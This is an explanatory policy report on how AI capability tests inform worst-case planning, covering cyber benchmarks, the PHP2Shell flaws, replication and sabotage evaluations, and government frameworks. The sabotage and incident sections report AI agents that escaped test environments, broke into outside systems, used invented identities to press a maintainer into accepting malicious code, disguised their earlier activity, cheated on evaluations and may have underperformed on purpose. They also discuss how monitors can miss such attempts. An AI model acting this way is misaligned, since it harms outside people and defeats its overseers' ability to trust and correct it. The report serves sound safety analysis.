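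AISI has run into the same problem. It rates its puzzles by how long they would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six puzzles rated at eight hours or more on every attempt.

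AISI got a usable measurement only by limiting how much text a model could process on each task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the calculation doesn't work. An official therefore has to choose between a restricted test that can rank the models but understates their ability, and an unrestricted test that the best models all pass. Neither test can determine how severe a worst case to assume.

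Testers respond by writing harder tests. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag exercises and another benchmark that it used to assess the High level. One of its newer tests has 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software in its internal systems. Astra broke into 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges. It also has to check that high scores are genuine, because it has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

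OpenAI's framework has a similar limit, because Critical is its highest level. A model that could break into two hardened systems and one that could break into two hundred would both be rated Critical. OpenAI could still strengthen the safeguards for the second model, but the threshold wouldn't require it.

Cost can help distinguish models after their scores have stopped rising. On a test of understanding software without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four tries, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced about a quarter as much output. Irregular estimated that each of Astra's successes would cost roughly a third as much if both models had the same price per unit of text. More people can afford to attempt a cheaper attack, which raises the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula even if the chance of success stays the same.

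### A check against events: the PHP flaws

Something close to the beginning of OpenAI's first scenario happened in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, that researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, while auditing it with OpenAI and Google models. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. News of them leaked before PHP's maintainers released patches on 21 October.

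Many people feared that attackers would use AI to break into websites faster than owners could update them. Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026) describes mass patching around the world. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, days before the patches, and reports "mass activity" soon after they came out. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that one security firm's decoy servers received requests that looked like attacks from only nine internet addresses over about 48 hours. The decoys could not be broken into, so OffSeq could count attempts but not successes.

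SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. This fits Arghire's account if most of the "mass activity" was scanning and failed attempts.

The Hacker News reported another unpatched risk on 23 October. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a related flaw that could also let attackers run code. PHP's maintainers rated it critical but said it affected only unusual configurations, so the number of sites at risk was probably much smaller.

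A similar case in July had gone worse. The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in* describes two flaws in WordPress, software for building websites, which attackers combined to take over sites without logging in. An AI model had helped to find the weakness. WordPress forced automatic updates because the risk was so high, but attacks began within hours of the repair. Searchlight Cyber, which reported the problem, held back the details to give owners time to update, but attackers worked out the exploit from the repair itself while millions of sites were still vulnerable.

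An official can therefore reasonably assume that a severe flaw in common software will lead to mass exploitation, but shouldn't treat it as certain. In the PHP case, emergency patching may have prevented the attacks, and careful intruders can stay hidden for months, so the case doesn't show that the fear was exaggerated. A worst-case assumption that leads people to act in time will often look wrong afterwards. Neither case provides evidence about power grids or banks, so the more severe scenarios remain largely untested.

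### Access gives the worst case a date

A developer's release conditions determine who can use the ability the tests measured. OpenAI offers vetted defenders a less restricted form of Astra, called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for demonstration exploits with Daybreak Blue, but only 2.4% with standard access. The worst case is therefore much milder for an ordinary customer than for someone who steals a vetted customer's account, a scenario OpenAI includes in its threat model. Ordinary customers may also find a way round the safeguards. In one set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a persistent attacker could still succeed.

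Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that these restrictions will prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to find and fix their own weaknesses.

The effect of the restrictions is also temporary, because other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of such a model can't monitor or ban its users or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

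If Epoch AI's estimate holds, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's cyber abilities by March or early April 2027. AISI's range would put the date between January and April. Until then, a planner can assume that most attackers with this ability have got past a developer's controls. Afterwards, the planner has to assume that any reasonably competent criminal group has such a model, without safeguards or monitoring.

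The date is uncertain because past lags may not repeat. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances, and AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict when open-weight models will match them. The lag also depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had similar cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched only the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges, but AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

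Developers can also close the gap in one field by training a model for it. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both at building exploits. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, but that adds little to a lag of six months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their strongest cyber models.

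AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equivalent models. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox repairs, and it built working exploits from 8 of them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done the same for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit, using repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. The harm a planner should assume for spring 2027 therefore depends partly on how quickly owners install updates, which tests of AI models cannot measure.

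## What do tests of autonomous replication and sabotage rule out?

In the biological and cyber scenarios, a person wants to cause harm, and the tests measure how much an AI model would help. Autonomous replication and sabotage do not require such a person. In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains resources, such as money and computers, and runs copies of itself without help. In sabotage, a misaligned system (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) undermines the organisation using it, perhaps by falsifying safety research or planting flaws in code.

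For autonomous replication and sabotage, the worst case depends on what the model would do unprompted as well as on what it can do. The number of attempts in the expected-harm formula depends on how the model tends to behave rather than on how many criminals there are. Testers can observe this behaviour, but a model that behaves well in tests may not do so in situations they didn't test.

Some analysts therefore assume that the model has bad intent, like a hostile employee, and ask how much damage it could do. This is similar to how HSE assumes the worst about a suspected carcinogen. The developer does not need to prove that the model's aims are good, but only the model's lack of ability then limits the worst case, so the developer has to rely on negative test results to set that limit.

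### Splitting replication into parts

Testers divide replication into steps and test each one safely, because releasing a model to see whether it spreads would be reckless. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, covers four stages: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time.

RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the original study, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the groups. That fell to nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and get model weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The study concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

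A model that succeeds at each part of a task may still fail at the whole. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries at each of four stages, which means its chance on any single try is about 6.7%. If it gets one try at each stage, it will complete all four about once in 50,000 attempts. If it gets ten tries at each, it will complete them once in 16. Which figure applies depends on whether a failed try ends the attempt, for instance because a cloud provider notices and closes the account, and tests of separate components can't measure that.

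Failing one step of a task can rule out the whole task, but only if the model has no way around that step. Failing identity checks would stop a model that had to open its own bank account, but it might not stop one that stole someone's login details or persuaded a person to help.

These scores come from models that are now well over a year old, so they can't set an upper limit on the worst case for current ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that newer AI agents, used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. It found that the agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

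URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of METR's assessment, reports that agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, compared with about 90% for human experts. It also reports that monitoring systems caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios.

How reassuring that catch rate is depends on the harm. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts and an agent makes ten independent ones, the monitor will almost certainly catch at least one, but the chance that at least one gets through is 89%. Catching the agent eventually is good enough if the developer can undo the damage, but not if a copy of the model has already left the company's systems.

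METR's evidence supports planning for a small, short-lived rogue deployment and gives some reason not to plan for one that survives a determined effort to remove it. But the assessment ended on 16 March 2026, before Mythos Preview came out, so it is weak evidence about the abilities of later models.

### Google DeepMind's inability argument

In 2025, Google DeepMind used the same kind of reasoning about sabotage. It published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. The argument has three steps:

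1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs stealth that matches the most skilled humans, and it also needs at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

If the premises are true, the conclusion holds whatever the model's aims are. Google DeepMind used published research and its own threat modelling to support the premise about what scheming requires, and tests on proxy tasks to support the premise about Gemini's abilities.

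Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on this safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises its clarity and thoughtful tests but finds both premises poorly supported.

Google DeepMind argued that an AI would need expert stealth to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, because similar oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from doing so. The reviewers found little evidence for this beyond the analogy with people, and they offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

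The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers count as severe. CrowdStrike is the better example because it required no long concealment. One bad change passed through ordinary checks and reached millions of machines. An AI agent could do the same only if it had access to a system that important. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

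The reviewers also described slower routes to harm. A model could weaken a company's safety systems, leaving a gap for a later model to exploit. Staff could create the same gap without any sabotage by relying on AI so heavily that they stopped checking its work. An unreliable model could also cause severe harm by mistake. Google DeepMind's claim was about scheming, so this last route does not refute it, but an official who read "cannot scheme" as "cannot cause a disaster" would fail to plan for such mistakes.

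The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if Gemini lacked an ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for narrow claims, such as that Gemini did not reliably show expert stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the more important claims that it lacked the stealth or awareness to cause harm in real use. The tests of awareness were narrow, the tests of stealth overlapped, and the safety case did not specify what tools or memory the model would have in real use. The safety case also could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

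The argument also won't hold for long, because models that understand their situation are more useful and developers are trying to build them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI had taken countermeasures. The agent wasn't Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the result is a good reason not to assume that newer systems lack basic awareness of their situation.

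Anthropic (2025) concluded more modestly that its evidence on Claude Opus 4 gave strong reassurance against harms that require long, highly reliable work without detection, and less reassurance against other harms. Such evidence probably can't support a stronger conclusion. It lets an official set aside a months-long secret campaign by that model, but not a single damaging change to an important system.

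### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of sabotage by Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's first claim is now that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Its February sabotage report for Opus 4.6 started instead with a claim about the model's goals, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). By April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview was examining whether that model could reason without leaving a readable trace, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

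Much of the remaining argument relies on the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic had not seen its models secretly working against it, but if the claim is wrong and the models could have hidden such behavior, that is much weaker evidence that they are safe. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that this claim could be wrong.

METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its assessment methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version,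 they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A verdict of "low" risk is much less informative when the assessment's methods are in doubt. As an invented example, suppose an official starts with a 20% belief that the risk is high, and the assessment would conclude "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. After reading "low", the official should still put the chance of high risk at about 14%. The verdict is somewhat reassuring, but not enough to rule out sabotage as a credible scenario.

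How long the verdict holds also depends on the reason for it. Good alignment training might make the next model safe too, but a capability limit gives no assurance about a model that exceeds it. The risk report covers models as of 15 July 2026, and Anthropic has released more capable ones since. An official who accepts METR's reasoning therefore has to ask for a new assessment with each substantial improvement in capability, even if the models' behaviour seems unchanged.

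The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions. METR had extensive non-public data for a companion review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through faster AI research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with much better access, METR could not say confidently whether they had. If AI is already speeding up research, limits on capability may also disappear sooner than past progress would suggest.

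### What happened when tests reached the real world

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests. All the agents were working on cybersecurity exercises, with some of their usual safeguards reduced or switched off.

| Who disclosed it | How the agents reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
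| OpenAI | They found a way out of an isolated test environment | Broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic | A configuration error left a connection open | Gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents |
| AISI | The testers had allowed access | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and to deceive the people who maintained it |

In the OpenAI case, the agents were trying to do well on a benchmark. According to Paubox (2026), they had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark.

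In Anthropic's cases, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner built all four exercises and that a set-up mistake connected them to real systems.

AISI's case involved the most deception. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at one exercise. In ten attempts, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept harmful code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

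Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It acted outside the scope in nine of its 43 attempts, or 21%, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The attempts were not independent, since some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In some cases, an error in the instructions also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But an agent sometimes went outside the scope even when it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

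### What the assumed scenarios had missed

Anthropic's threat model for sabotage concerns an AI that uses its position inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering safety research. The agents in these incidents, however, were pursuing their assigned tasks, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of trying to solve a hard exercise. Planners can therefore base a credible scenario on a persistent agent with an ordinary goal and too much access, without assuming a hidden, long-term aim.

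People still disagree about how much the incidents reveal about the models. Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company later backed away from this claim. Whether the cause was misconfiguration or misaligned goals matters for prevention, because better test environments would not fix a model with hostile aims. It matters less for deciding how much damage to plan for, since an agent that breaks into a company to win an exercise can do the same immediate harm as one that intends to hurt the company.

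The incidents also weaken the assumption that a model needs situational awareness to be dangerous. Claude reached real systems while working under instructions that wrongly described them as simulated, and it might have stopped if it had understood its situation better. These cases do not disprove Google DeepMind's premise, which concerned severe harm by a scheming model, but they show that a test result of "poor situational awareness" is not straightforwardly good news.

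Replication tests also had a gap, because an unauthorised project can evidently outlast the agent that started it even if no agent has the abilities needed to steal and install a model. RepliBench tests whether a model can copy its weights and keep the copy running. In AISI's exercise, no agent copied itself, but one left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and continued the project.

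Some of the mistaken assumptions were about the testers themselves. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. Its security team noticed the activity through general monitoring, not monitoring set up for the exercise.

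Anthropic's search for incidents is a more direct check on the claim that a developer would notice misbehaviour. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. The fourth dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The company already had the record, so the delay did not depend on the model being exceptionally stealthy. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about how many incidents have occurred, but a seven-month delay in detection would be far too long in a real emergency.

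Ordinary caution did, however, defeat the most serious attempts in AISI's case, which fits METR's view that limited capability was keeping the risk low. One member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. But AISI described the margin as narrow in several cases, because it depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier that would also stop a more capable agent.

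On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also rates Astra as Critical for cyber-offence, so both the tendency to attack and the ability to do so had increased. Anyone who had excluded this scenario in July because the agents were too clumsy to succeed had good reason to include it again within two months.

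## How do governments use capability tests when they set risk levels?

A test result can change how a government protects people only if someone measures what a model can do, someone advises on what harm to plan for, and someone has the power to require safeguards. Governments usually give these jobs to different bodies and often leave part of the work to the developer.

| Government | Who measures capability | Who decides what harm to plan for | Who can require safeguards |
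|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI | The Cabinet Office and lead departments | Nobody has a general power over advanced models |
| US (federal) | CAISI, and agencies running a classified cyber benchmark | No public process specific to AI | Nobody has a general power, but the government can make requests or use export controls |
| EU | Developers and outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Developers, whose work the Commission's AI Office reviews | The Commission |
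| California | Developers | Legislators fixed the severity; developers choose the capability thresholds | The attorney general can penalise developers that break their own published rules |

Governments publish capability test scores, and some laws attach consequences to capability, but the step from a score to an estimate of how much harm a model could cause is usually secret, missing or left to the company. There is little public evidence that the scores reach the people who plan for worst cases.

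### The UK tests models and plans for emergencies separately

AISI belongs to the UK's science and technology department. It tests models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities and for autonomy, and tries to break their safeguards. It does this by agreement with developers, often before release. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. No UK law requires developers to submit models to AISI or to act on its findings.

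AISI publishes its results as measures of ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It also found that testers needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. These figures help a planner judge how hard misuse would be, but they don't include estimates of casualties or costs.

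The Cabinet Office plans for national emergencies using a classified National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The 2023 register describes the method:

1. Departments and experts identify risks that might need a national response, and each risk gets a lead department.
2. The lead department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of the risk once highly unlikely variations have been discounted.
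3. Officials estimate how likely that scenario is, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for attacks. For an attack, they consider the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the vulnerability of the targets.
4. They score the impact on a five-point scale, taking account of deaths and injuries, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and other effects.
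5. Other departments and outside experts challenge the assessment, and officials then place the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

For example, the register's pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die, which implies a death rate of about 2.5% among those infected. A hospital planner can use those figures directly. Unlike HSE's precautionary method, the register also requires an estimate of likelihood, even for attacks that have never happened.

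An AI test result could affect two steps of this method. In the third step, which considers the attackers' capability, a high score would raise the estimated likelihood of an existing scenario without making the scenario any worse. In the second step, a result could change the worst case itself. Suppose a department had left a home-made virus out of its scenario for a small terrorist group because hardly any such group could make one. Good evidence that AI had removed that obstacle would be a reason to include it, since the variation would no longer be highly unlikely.

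Both routes are inferences from how the method works. The published method does not mention capability tests of AI models, and the public register does not attribute any scenario to an AISI result. Officials may link test results to scenarios in the classified version. The 2023 register treated AI itself as a chronic risk (a long-running pressure on the country), so it gave AI no worst-case scenario of its own. In 2025, the government moved chronic risks into a separate publication.

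The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber-attacks, also advises planners on AI threats. In May 2025, it judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective over the following two years. This advice concerns harm, but it is an intelligence judgement about attackers in general and does not depend on any one model reaching a particular test score.

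Researchers have shown that the British method can be applied directly to AI. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes a project that used it for Australia. Sixty-four experts in AI and governance assessed five national-scale threats, including unreliable actions by AI agents, and the researchers concluded that existing protections against the risks of general-purpose AI were inadequate. The scenarios rested on the experts' judgement. A first British assessment would probably work the same way, with test results among the evidence the experts read.

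### The US has a threshold, but it is secret

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. CAISI can measure and advise, but these agreements don't give it the power to stop a release.

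NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on misuse and published a second version in January 2025. The guidance recommends that developers consider how much marginal risk a model creates. That question is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, but wrong for an official planning for emergencies. If anyone can already download a model that helps to attack hospitals, a second, equally capable model may add almost no marginal risk, but the hospitals still need to prepare for the attack.

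The NTIA, the Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications and internet policy, linked evidence to action more explicitly in a 2024 report on open-weight models. The report includes a grid that matches indicators of risk to possible responses. The agency responsible for a scenario could do nothing, restrict the release of certain classes of model, add security controls to fine-tuning services, or restrict access to specific materials. Restricting materials matters because the best response to a biological capability may be to control what a laboratory can buy. But the NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, and it recommended monitoring open-weight models at that stage instead of restricting them.

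President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, goes further by tying a model's official status to a measured ability. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

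So the order describes how a test leads to a label, but it does not publicly connect the label to any particular harm. The consequences for the developer are mild. Participation is voluntary and mainly gives the government and selected partners early access to the model. A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing those partners. According to the White House's fact sheet, the order also directs agencies to prioritise defending government computer systems. Officials can do that without waiting for any particular model's score.

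The US government did not release the details of its voluntary AI safety tests when it finalized them. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the official had not immediately explained what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. More than a month later, the White House still had not published the testing framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

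Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models, which suggests that capability is not the only criterion. Cost is a poor substitute for a test score when the worry is cyber-attack, because a cheap model can be good at hacking. There may be good reasons for the exemption, such as sparing small developers the burden, but a planner shouldn't assume that the government has found an exempt model harmless.

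### Did test results lead to restrictions on release?

Two American cases from June 2026 come close to a government using capability tests to set a risk level. In one, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners. The company's announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, confirms that the US government requested the limit after OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) attributes the request to the White House.

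Accounts differ on how much control the government had. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes about 20 organisations as government-approved. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that the government approved the partners or was only told about them.

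OpenAI did not give the government's reason for the request, but its announcement includes the company's test results. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cyber-attacks. It also said benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

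Officials therefore knew something about the model's abilities when they made the request, and it is reasonable to suspect that those abilities worried them. No public document shows which result mattered or what harm the officials had in mind. If Sol's cyber ability was the reason, the government acted at a lower capability level than the one at which OpenAI's framework would have halted development. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but said it should not become the normal process, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

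The other case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Miller (2026) reported on 30 June, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that the Commerce Department had removed export limits on both models after reviewing national security concerns. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the limits began after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and that the company still did not know why. A supply-chain concern is about whether the government can rely on a company, so this case is even weaker evidence that a test score led to a restriction.

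### The EU asks developers to connect capability to risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based on a model's capabilities. In practice, the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so it uses the amount of computing in place of a capability test.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The code's chapter on safety and security covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of them, the developer works through roughly this sequence:

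1. It writes scenarios describing how the model could cause the harm.
2. It tests the model and models the risk, then estimates both the probability and the severity of the harm.
3. It defines measurable risk tiers in terms of capability. It may add the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk to the definition.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it.

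Murray and colleagues cite the code as a framework that emphasises risk modelling, the step that SaferAI's work with experts tries to supply. A developer can meet the requirement with a qualitative estimate, so the code does not require developers to estimate the number of deaths.

The safety margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers failed to bring out its full ability, and that users get round the safeguards. Suppose a developer believes a model enters a dangerous tier when it can solve 60% of a set of tasks. If better tools might add 10 points after release and the testers might have missed another 5, the developer should act when the model scores 45%. The code specifies what the margin must cover but not how large it must be, so two careful companies could choose very different margins.

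The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. On a plain reading, a developer whose model has reached the top tier, as OpenAI's Astra has, must describe a worse one. This helps with worst-case planning because the company has to write down the next bad scenario before a model is capable of it.

The EU system documents the link between capability and risk more clearly than any other system in force, although the developer draws most of that link and the AI Office reviews the work. The act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and, if the results raise a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict the model or order its withdrawal. A government test can therefore lead to a binding restriction under EU law, but the law does not specify a score that would trigger one.

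### California and New York fix the harm and leave the capability open

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from the other end. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

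- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyber-attack, or acts in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft by a person, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law considers a form of marginal risk, because it excludes harm from information that a model provides if substantially the same information is available from other public sources.

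SB 53 does not specify how capable a model must be before it poses such a risk. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining the thresholds it uses to decide this, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow the published framework. Two developers could therefore both comply while setting very different capability thresholds for the same 50-casualty risk.

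New York's RAISE Act originally defined the harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The state then agreed to amendments that brought the act close to California's law, including the same threshold of more than 50 people. The act takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a third in Illinois and describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

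Fixing the severity in law prevents a company from escaping its duties by deciding that 50 deaths is too few to matter. But that figure is the minimum for an incident to fall under the law, and a planner who used it as the worst case would prepare for far too little. The British pandemic scenario assumes nearly 17,000 times as many deaths. California can still influence the missing link through how it applies the law, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

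### Congress and a common hazard scale

Members of Congress have proposed that federal bodies do more of the work these laws leave to developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before release. Whether a developer had to take part would depend on how much computing it used in training.

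In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would let federal law override state AI rules for three years. Under the draft, licensed independent bodies would audit developers and assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. Each company would still write the first version of how capabilities could lead to harm, and an auditor would judge it.

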